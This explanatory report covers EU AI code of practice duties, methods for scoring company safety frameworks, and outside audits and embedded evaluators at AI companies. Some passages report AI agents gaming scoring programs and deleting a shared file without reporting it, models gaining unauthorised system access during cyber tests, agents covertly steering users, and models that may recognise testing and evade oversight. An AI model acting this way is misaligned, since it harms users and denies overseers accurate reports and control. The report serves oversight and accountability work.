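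Norwick must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The incident counts as resolved once Norwick has taken corrective measures, so the company's own actions determine when the 60 days begin. The attack also casts doubt on Norwick's claim that its safeguards were sufficient, so the company has reason to update the model report and reassess the risk. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, companies have had a standard form for these reports since 4 November 2025.

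Companies have to keep their records on an incident for at least five years, and documents on a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after its release. They have to record their main decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods, and show these records to the AI Office on request.

### Whether the instructions are practical enough

Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, argue that the code specifies what companies must measure but gives no concrete method for measuring it, and that each company has to invent its own approach to risk management. Some of the wording they quote is not in the final chapter. They also take "trigger points" to be fixed amounts of computation, although companies can define them in several other ways.

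Their criticism is too broad. A company will find plenty of practical instructions on how to equip its testers, whom to make responsible for risk and how to protect its model weights, but very little on how to turn test results into an estimate of harm or where to set limits. Norwick could follow every step and still be unable to tell whether half was a sensible limit.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks, which makes their results difficult for both regulators and companies to compare. It adds that most tests have focused on ordinary public release and have less consistently covered special arrangements for trusted users, which can change the risk.

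Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, describes a problem of power, in which the AI Office enforces rules whose key terms the companies partly define, including what "safe" means and when testing can stop. Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would show these choices without dictating them, and says that companies do not currently have to disclose them as decisions. That is only partly true of the code's signatories, which must explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed and keep a record of their reasons for choosing their methods, though the public has no right to see those explanations.

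### How well the chapter fits AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* finds the code "comparatively comprehensive and adaptive" on whether agents perform as intended. Under the code, companies have to test models with the tools that users are likely to give them, and to look for unexpected behaviour. The code's list of possible sources of risk includes collusion between AI systems and the ability to evade human oversight.

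It is more critical of the safeguards. Filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, but an agent can do harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent. In one of the paper's examples, a hijacked agent that advises on money or health keeps giving mostly helpful answers while gradually steering the user's choices. The code mentions tools for identifying and monitoring agents but does not require them, and it does not discuss emergency stops. Outside tests happen at intervals, so they can easily miss misuse that builds up slowly.

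The same weakness could affect Norwick. If a customer builds Norwick 4 into an agent, the agent might send it a request to list the machines on a network, then one to explain an error message, and later one to write a short program. A filter that checks one request at a time could let all three through, even if together they amount to an attack.

The chapter applies to companies that provide models, but the agent may belong to someone else. Companies must consider foreseeable uses and monitor the model inside any agents they sell themselves, but they have much less control over an agent that a customer has built. According to the paper, companies will probably also have difficulty tracing harm to a particular model when several tools and firms were involved. Requiring only reasonable suspicion makes reporting easier, but somebody still has to notice the model's part in the harm, and the customer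 may hold most of the evidence.

The criticism is fair on safeguards and reporting but weaker on testing. A revised code could require companies to monitor whole sequences of actions, but it could not by itself bind businesses that build agents on other companies' models.

### The case for leaving companies discretion

The drafters defend flexibility mainly by arguing that the science is unsettled. The chapter describes finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge" and says that a company should get credit for an alternative that is at least as safe and more efficient. A compulsory test, like the indicators that the chairs dropped, could soon have gone out of date, and companies might have trained their models to pass it.

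Suitable safeguards also depend on how a company releases its model. A company that lets anyone download the weights cannot rely on a filter running on its own servers, but one that keeps the weights private can. Because no single list of safeguards would have suited both, the chapter requires a result, such as robustness against people who try to defeat the safeguards, and lets each company choose how to achieve it.

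This argument is strong for methods, where the company usually knows more than the regulator and has to give reasons that officials can examine, but much weaker for the level of risk. Norwick's engineers know best how to measure whether their model can break into a network, but that gives them no special authority to decide how many successful attacks the public should accept. They also work for a company that earns money from the release. CSET observed in July 2025 that acceptable risk was almost universally undefined in the industry, and that commercial interests could easily interfere with caution. The code improves on that by making each company write down its limit and defend it to the AI Office. A common minimum for the four compulsory risks would go further and still leave companies free to choose their tests and safeguards.

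### A narrower code for AI-generated content

The EU's second AI code, published in June 2026, covers a much smaller subject. The AI Act requires companies to mark content that their systems generate, and requires professional users to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes a section for each group. Providers of generative systems commit to machine-readable marking of audio, images, video and text, and to related means of detecting it. Marking techniques include watermarks (signals hidden in the content itself) and metadata (information attached to the file). The section for professional users covers visible disclosure of deepfakes and of AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

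Companies that make marking and detection tools can also sign the first section, although the marking duty does not apply to them directly. An organisation can sign one section or both but cannot pick individual commitments. About 190 organisations have signed, compared with the 24 that *Regulating AI Agents* counts for the general-purpose code. The difference is weak evidence of which code is better, because far more organisations make or publish AI-generated content than build the most advanced models.

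Organisations had to sign by 27 July 2026 to appear on the first public list, but can still join. The duties took effect on 2 August. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, gave providers of generative systems already on the market by that date until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement. Content available before 2 August does not need a mark.

This code leaves less to judgement than the safety chapter because its task is easier to define. An inspector can check whether a detector recognises a sample of a system's output without first deciding how much risk society should accept. Companies that decline to sign may have to compare their own methods with the code point by point, and may receive more requests for information from national authorities.

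## How companies' written safety policies are compared

Outsiders can compare a company's safety framework with a code to find what the framework leaves out, or with other companies' frameworks to find which company promises more. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions about the same framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the risks that twelve companies' policies covered in December 2025. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA included manipulation, so Anthropic and OpenAI were not unusual in leaving it out. The omission was still a gap when compared with the European code, whose safety chapter requires companies to cover four risks, including harmful manipulation.

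A gap in a company's public policy does not prove that it has broken the code, since it may have covered the risk in another document. Anthropic, for example, has published a separate compliance framework. Still, comparing policies with a code measures them against a fixed standard, whereas a ranking only compares companies with each other. The top-ranked company may fall short of the code, and the bottom-ranked one may satisfy it.

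Before the European code existed, researchers compared companies' safety policies with British government guidance instead. One review, described in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), checked company statements against 42 practices the government had proposed.

### Choosing criteria and deciding what counts as meeting them

Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric when only four companies had published frameworks. It covers whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check either. The rubric divides these questions into seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators. To judge a framework's "robustness", for instance, an assessor looks for safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision. The assessor grades the framework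 from A to F on each criterion.

The paper did not grade any real company. Its grades are also hard to tell apart, since a framework that "mostly satisfies" a criterion gets a B and one that satisfies its "core aspects" gets a C. The paper concedes that assessors may struggle with the middle grades, and that few people have the expertise to use the rubric credibly.

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, made the criteria more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the company has stated the maximum risk it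 will accept in each area, and describing a scenario is enough to meet it.

The study scores each company on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A bare mention gets 10 percent, and a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps gets 50 percent. For all 780 combinations of company and criterion, the study gives the score, any relevant quotations, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can see what to change in its policy to raise its score.

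METR's *Common Elements* uses a much simpler test, counting how many policies contain each of nine elements without scoring them. Security for model weights appears in eleven of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing in seven. All twelve contain something on accountability. Yet when Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies on risk governance, which overlaps heavily with accountability, the median was 20 percent. Both findings can be true because METR counted any relevant commitment, while SaferAI wanted risk committees, internal auditors and a named risk officer.

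Small differences in wording cause many of the difficult cases. Google DeepMind's framework says that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", which one assessor could count as a commitment and another could dismiss. SaferAI's rule is that "may" scores lower than "will". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks change over time, adds a rule for lists. If a company promises to test for several risks "including" cyberattacks, dropping cyberattacks counts as a real change, but it doesn't if the list begins "for example", because the promise never depended on the examples. Another assessor could reasonably choose a different rule, but without any rule the same sentence might get different scores in two companies' policies.

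### Which documents to read

SaferAI's 2024 assessment used every public document, including research papers and the reports that companies publish with new models. Stelling and colleagues used only the frameworks, because a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe a one-off experiment. Using every document could also have favored large companies, which publish far more than small ones.

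The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on more than their written safety policies. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and draws on policies, model reports, safety benchmarks, news reports and a questionnaire sent to each company. Its 37 indicators fall into six areas, only one of which is about safety frameworks. The institute used SaferAI's indicators for that area, but its own panel of seven experts did the grading.

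The wider evidence makes the index more useful for judging a company's overall conduct, but less useful for judging its written policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both received a D- for safety frameworks without having published one, and the institute attributes these grades largely to Chinese regulation. DeepSeek, which operates under the same regulation and has not published a framework either, received an F.

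### Checking whether assessors agree

Suppose two assessors compare the safety framework of Norwick, an invented company, with 40 measures from a code of practice. They work separately and mark each measure as met or unmet.

| | Second assessor: met | Second assessor: unmet |
|---|---|---|
| **First assessor: met** | 18 | 4 |
| **First assessor: unmet** | 4 | 14 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 measures, so their raw agreement is 0.80. That sounds high, but two people who marked the measures at random would also agree quite often. Each assessor marked 22 measures as met and 18 as unmet. If they had distributed those marks at random, the expected agreement would be:

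(22/40 × 22/40) + (18/40 × 18/40) = 0.3025 + 0.2025 = 0.505

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here, the assessors matched 32 times out of 40, a raw agreement of 0.80. Chance alone would give about 20 matches. Kappa leaves those out, so it is 12 out of the remaining 20, or 0.60.

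Both assessors would give Norwick the same total score, 55 percent, because each found that it met 22 measures, even though they disagree about eight of the measures. If the first assessor had been more lenient than the second on all eight, the scores would have been 65 and 45 percent. That 20-point difference is larger than the gap between most of the companies in SaferAI's study.

Kappa's own weakness is that it depends on how common each answer is. Suppose Norwick had a much fuller framework, and the assessors both said "met" on 30 measures, both said "unmet" on two and split the other eight evenly. Raw agreement would still be 0.80, but kappa would fall to about 0.22, because two people who say "met" most of the time will often match by chance. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a study of a problem with AI tests, contains a real case in which pooling eight variables left raw agreement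 at 0.759 but lowered expected chance agreement from 0.693 to 0.554. Kappa therefore rose although the coders had not agreed any more often. Publishing both raw agreement and kappa is safer.

Measures of agreement need a further adjustment for grades, because an A is closer to a B than to an F. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) recommends a weighted kappa for ordered scales and says that assessors should state which weights they used. On a six-grade scale, a disagreement between A and F counts five times as much as one between A and B under linear weights, and 25 times as much under quadratic weights. The paper also advises assessors to calculate agreement before they discuss the grades. Agreement calculated afterwards may be high only because one assessor persuaded the others.

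Alaga and colleagues saw the same danger in Delphi studies, in which experts grade a framework, discuss one another's reasons and then grade it again. The discussion can expose a misreading, but participants may also shift their grades towards those of the most prominent expert instead of following the best argument.

Readers can learn little from the main comparisons about how closely the reviewers agreed. At SaferAI, one researcher gave each initial score, two others reviewed it, and the team worked on the disagreements until few remained. This probably caught errors, but it didn't produce the two independent sets of scores needed to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. The Future of Life Institute averages its reviewers' grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that some gave an A and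 others an F.

Zhu measured agreement in the coding, with mixed success. A Claude model helped with the first round, and three later runs of the same model agreed closely with one another. But no person other than Zhu coded the documents independently, and several runs of one model can easily repeat the same mistake. Anthropic, which develops Claude, is also one of the companies in the study.

### What the comparisons found

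Five companies appear in both SaferAI's study and the 2026 index.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: overall score | Future of Life Institute: safety frameworks | Future of Life Institute: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on both lists, but neither scores well. Among all twelve companies in SaferAI's study, the median was 18 percent and Cohere came last with 8 percent. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately measured a young industry against practices that other industries had developed over decades. SaferAI's criteria resemble parts of the European code, but the researchers did not map one onto the other, so Anthropic's 34 percent doesn't mean that it complies with a third of the code.

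The study's "peer ceiling" is a more useful figure. It is the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. That company would score 54 percent (51 percent in the study's summary), three times the median. It would score 75 percent on governance, where the median is 20, but only 39 percent on analysing risks, where the median is 17. Companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but none seems to have written a good policy on how much risk to accept. The European code has a similar imbalance.

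The studies also find similar faults. SaferAI gave every company less than 25 percent for defining the risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could check, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained of missing quantitative thresholds, too few independent audits and unclear authority over decisions. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence it supplied.

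Whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher depends on what the assessors read. Meta scores one point higher in SaferAI's study because its framework describes in more detail how a model might cause a catastrophe and how the company will monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, a project that also considers research and model reports, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. On the 2026 index, xAI has a better grade for its framework than Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud but a lower overall score than either.

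G42, an Emirati company, came third in SaferAI's study with 24 percent. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The score may still be right, and readers can check it against the published reasoning, but a company advised by its assessor will tend to write what the assessor is looking for.

Scores also go out of date quickly. SaferAI's study used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic replaced it in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by the time of METR's *Published company policies*. The two columns of grades for Anthropic therefore apply to a later policy than the percentage beside them does. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July 2026.

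### How weights can reverse a ranking

SaferAI weights its four groups of criteria equally, which puts Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI. If the first two groups counted for 30 percent each and the last two for 20 percent each, OpenAI would be ahead.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% |
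| Risk governance | 49% | 35% |
| **Total with equal weights** | **34.25%** | **33.25%** |
| **Total with weights of 30, 30, 20 and 20** | **32.1%** | **32.6%** |

Both sets of weights are defensible. Someone who thinks a company can't reduce a risk it hasn't identified would favour the second set. Anthropic's lead would grow if governance counted for more, as it would for someone who thinks good analysis is useless when executives can ignore it. Anthropic loses the lead once the first two groups count for a little over 28 percent each, so a fairly small difference of opinion can change the ranking. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* recommends trying other weights before treating a small difference as meaningful, and the one-point lead here reverses when the weights change.

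The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide how much each consideration counts within an area. One reviewer may care most about whether a framework has measurable limits, and another about who can stop a launch. This makes use of their expertise, but two companies can get different grades because their reviewers had different priorities. The institute then gives all six areas equal weight in the overall grade.

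Adding scores together also lets a strength in one area offset a serious weakness in another. Alaga and colleagues therefore advise against a single overall grade. They say a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even with an A for everything else. If one number is needed, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance.

Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them can also change the ranking. For example, a framework that would hardly reduce risk might score 0.1 for effectiveness but 0.9 for both adherence and assurance, because the company follows it closely and explains it well. Its average is 0.63, which is higher than that of a mediocre framework with 0.5 for everything. When the scores are multiplied, the first framework gets 0.081 and the second gets 0.125. The paper's formula also puts a weight in front of each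 score, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they change every company's product by the same factor.

### Comparing a policy with its earlier versions

A company can also loosen its policy between assessments. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework and two of Google DeepMind's. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind first defined one threshold partly by whether a model could double the pace of AI research seen between 2020 and 2024. It later changed this test to whether a model could substantially accelerate research from "historical rates". An assessor who read only the new version might not realise that the threshold had once been more precise.

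Zhu measures how companies' safety policies change by tracing 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recording whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, moved, removed or added each one. A change counts as material if it affects, for example, the commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act or how strong the obligation is. Zhu then checks whether someone reading the company's own account of the revision would have learned of the change.

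For 64 percent of material changes, the company's account did not fully identify what had changed. The figure was 30 percent under a looser standard, which accepts an account that mentions the right subject without describing the change. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70 percent of weakenings out of their accounts, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

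Some of the weakening may have been sensible, such as dropping a test that no longer provides useful information. The finding about disclosure is more troubling, because a company with a good reason for a change has little reason not to disclose it. But a change that is explained may still be unwise. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with giving extensive public reasons when it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, while the Future of Life Institute wants the company to reverse the decision.

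California requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, and the European code requires it to record how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that companies should also have to list each change. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy with each new version of its main policy, which shows every alteration, but readers must work out which ones matter. Requiring a list would add little burden under either set of rules and would save assessors much of the work of tracing commitments by hand.

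### What a score can miss

Comparing written policies is best for finding missing measures and much less reliable for finding weak ones. An assessor can see that a company has set a threshold without knowing whether it is low enough to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also score well for having outside audits even if it chooses auditors who lack expertise or independence.

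Reading a company's policy also doesn't reveal whether the company follows it. xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying report that its framework had led readers to expect, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies have an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary promises. Checking this requires audits, tests and evidence from inside the company.

Companies also score higher for disclosing more, so one with careful staff and a short public policy can score below one with a long policy that nobody follows. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and only five of the nine companies answered its questionnaire. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can raise its grade slightly just by responding. There is a case for rewarding openness, since outsiders cannot rely on precautions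 they know nothing about, but a regulator that can demand documents has less need to mark companies down for not disclosing.

The same criteria may not suit every company. Cohere came last in SaferAI's study, and METR's *Common Elements* notes that Cohere's framework, like NVIDIA's, emphasises risks in particular fields of use rather than catastrophic ones. Cohere dismissed some catastrophic risks because it considered the research on them immature. Critics can dispute that judgement, but a company with less capable models may need fewer precautions against a model copying itself.

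Companies with identical written policies would get the same score, even though a policy can be adequate for one company and inadequate for another. Suppose Norwick and a start-up both promise to run a full set of safety tests every six months. Norwick releases one model a year and keeps the weights on its own servers, so it can withdraw a model that fails. The start-up releases a new version every month and lets anyone download it. It could release five versions between one set of tests and the next, and it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

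## How outsiders check whether companies follow their own policies

To judge a company's conduct and not just its written policy, outsiders have to find out whether staff follow the policy, whether the same safeguards cover all of the company's models and users, and whether the company keeps to its standards when doing so becomes expensive.

Outsiders use evidence ranging from public documents to what assessors see while working inside the company. More access usually provides better evidence, but it also tends to give the company more control over what the public learns.

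### Public documents

Companies sometimes disclose their own lapses. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on one group of contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Outsiders could not have found it by reading the company's policy, and they would probably have missed it when testing the public chatbot.

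The company chooses what goes into such a report. The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing much that it could have kept quiet, but points out that readers have to presume it did not leave out the worst. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Outsiders can therefore establish a fault from public documents if the company admits one, or if a promised document never appears, as happened with Grok 4, but they can't rule out others.

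### Tests of released models

Outsiders can test a released model without relying on the company's account of it. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test's 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

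Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. That gap is much larger than the one between Gemini 4 Neon and the best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which cheated in 0.8 percent. A single safety grade for Google would hide most of this variation, and a customer who trusted the company because of one model's results could easily end up using the other.

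The scores do not show why the two models differ. Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and Google may have put less effort into training one model against cheating, or it may have taken equal care with both and had less success with one. Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios, so problems that need different fixes can produce the same score. A model would score 8 percent if it always cheated in two scenarios and never in the rest, but it could also score 8 percent by cheating occasionally in all of them.

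Neither score shows whether Google complied with a code. The European code sets no maximum rate of cheating. If its safety chapter covers Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google could have followed every step and still released a model that cheats in most runs. Gemini 4 Neon could have scored 8.0 percent even if Google had skipped the entire procedure. A bad score is a good reason to ask for the company's records, but outsiders still need those records to judge compliance.

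Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This makes the scores harder to game, but it also prevents other researchers from judging whether the scenarios are fair. Tests of released models also don't cover models that companies use only internally. Anthropic disclosed one such model, Model 2, in its August report and has no plans to release it.

### Whistleblowers

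Employees know things that outsiders can't learn by testing a finished model, such as whether an executive overruled the safety team. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tried out an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it after the article appeared.

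An employee who reports that a company has broken its own policy sees only part of the company and may be mistaken or have a grievance, so a regulator usually needs documents or a second witness before it can act. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence, because staff may be under pressure to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose their vested shares if they did not sign an agreement never to criticise the company. California's SB 53 now protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a skipped test may have to rely on weaker protections.

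### Audits with confidential access

An auditor can look for problems more systematically than a whistleblower. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as outsiders using confidential information to verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole company and not just its products, since a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has used it. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

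| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Judge mainly a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
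| AAL-3 | Take fewer assumptions on trust and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Do all this and also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels measure how thoroughly an auditor has examined a company, so a company can undergo an AAL-2 audit and get a poor result. They also imply that a company determined to mislead its auditors might currently succeed.

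Companies usually give outside assessors access through private contracts, and they can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for terms that stop companies shopping around for a lenient auditor, and for a body like the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors. Several contributors to their paper work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but would also benefit from more of it.

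A company can discover problems in its own records while preparing them for outside review. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Anthropic had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across them in August only because they were assembling records for METR, an outside organisation, to read. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had hidden the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

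### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so readers can see how an outside opinion changes as the models do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on internal documents, written answers and interviews. In a review of Claude Opus 4.6 the following March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misconduct was "very low but not negligible". But it thought several supporting claims were weak, partly because the model might have recognised when Anthropic was testing it. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

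By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of how likely its models were to cause a catastrophe through misalignment from very low to low. A model is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this estimate for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

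The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk, as of July, was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

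METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do enough damage, the conclusion will stop being true as they improve. The method might also have missed a higher risk, so it provides only weak evidence that the risk is low. Both points would matter to a regulator deciding whether a company's safety measures are adequate, but they would be missing from a headline about the agreement.

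METR had much more access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it saw. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

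*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what confidential access adds. In its public report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the estimate was to two.

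Differences this small can affect compliance when a model is close to a threshold in a company's framework. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic were both well informed and looked at much of the same evidence, yet they could not settle whether the company had reached that threshold.

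### Assessors placed inside companies

Anthropic announced its closest arrangement with an evaluator on 15 October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" because it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but it gives evaluators other than METR less access and more limited rights to publish.

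OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that each has access to the material its assessment needs. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to check four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers. Two of these claims are that training did not encourage such behaviour and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

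OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It can also ask Apollo to delay publication. Under a stricter rule, Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could seriously limit checks on compliance, since the best evidence that a team skipped a test is often the account of a colleague who saw it happen. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can still disclose the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions.

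Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI says it is fulfilling a different promise, made under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible.

An assessor inside a company can see whether staff follow a procedure when nobody has prepared for an inspection, and may be able to raise a problem before a model is released. But six people can watch only a small part of a large company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

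Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic can also revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for a government.

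The criticism about authority is stronger than the one about independence. METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, even when the company could have vetoed them, so its social ties have not kept it quiet. But it could not make Anthropic act on those findings. METR itself described the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* as "not designed to provide robust accountability". It assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with confidential access, and the companies approved which private facts could appear but not the final report.

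### When a company changes its own policy

In the best-known case of a company loosening its own policy, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised that decision and objected that Anthropic's separate compliance framework was weaker and had no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. An auditor who compared Anthropic's conduct with the new version of the policy would find no breach of the dropped promise.

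Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length in an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He argued that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry only if it stays among the leading companies, and listed safety measures that had cost it money or lost it political goodwill, such as strong biological safeguards and support for SB 53. He also accepted that some of Calvin's other examples were mistakes.

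The reply is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's overall record. A company that stops alone may let less careful rivals overtake it. But the promise to stop was most valuable when keeping it would hurt the company, and Anthropic removed it before outsiders could see whether the company would keep it. Regulators have reason to be wary of relying on any commitment that a company can withdraw on its own.

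Companies can also change their thresholds between reports. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. Someone comparing the two reports has to work out whether the models became riskier, the company changed its thresholds, or both.

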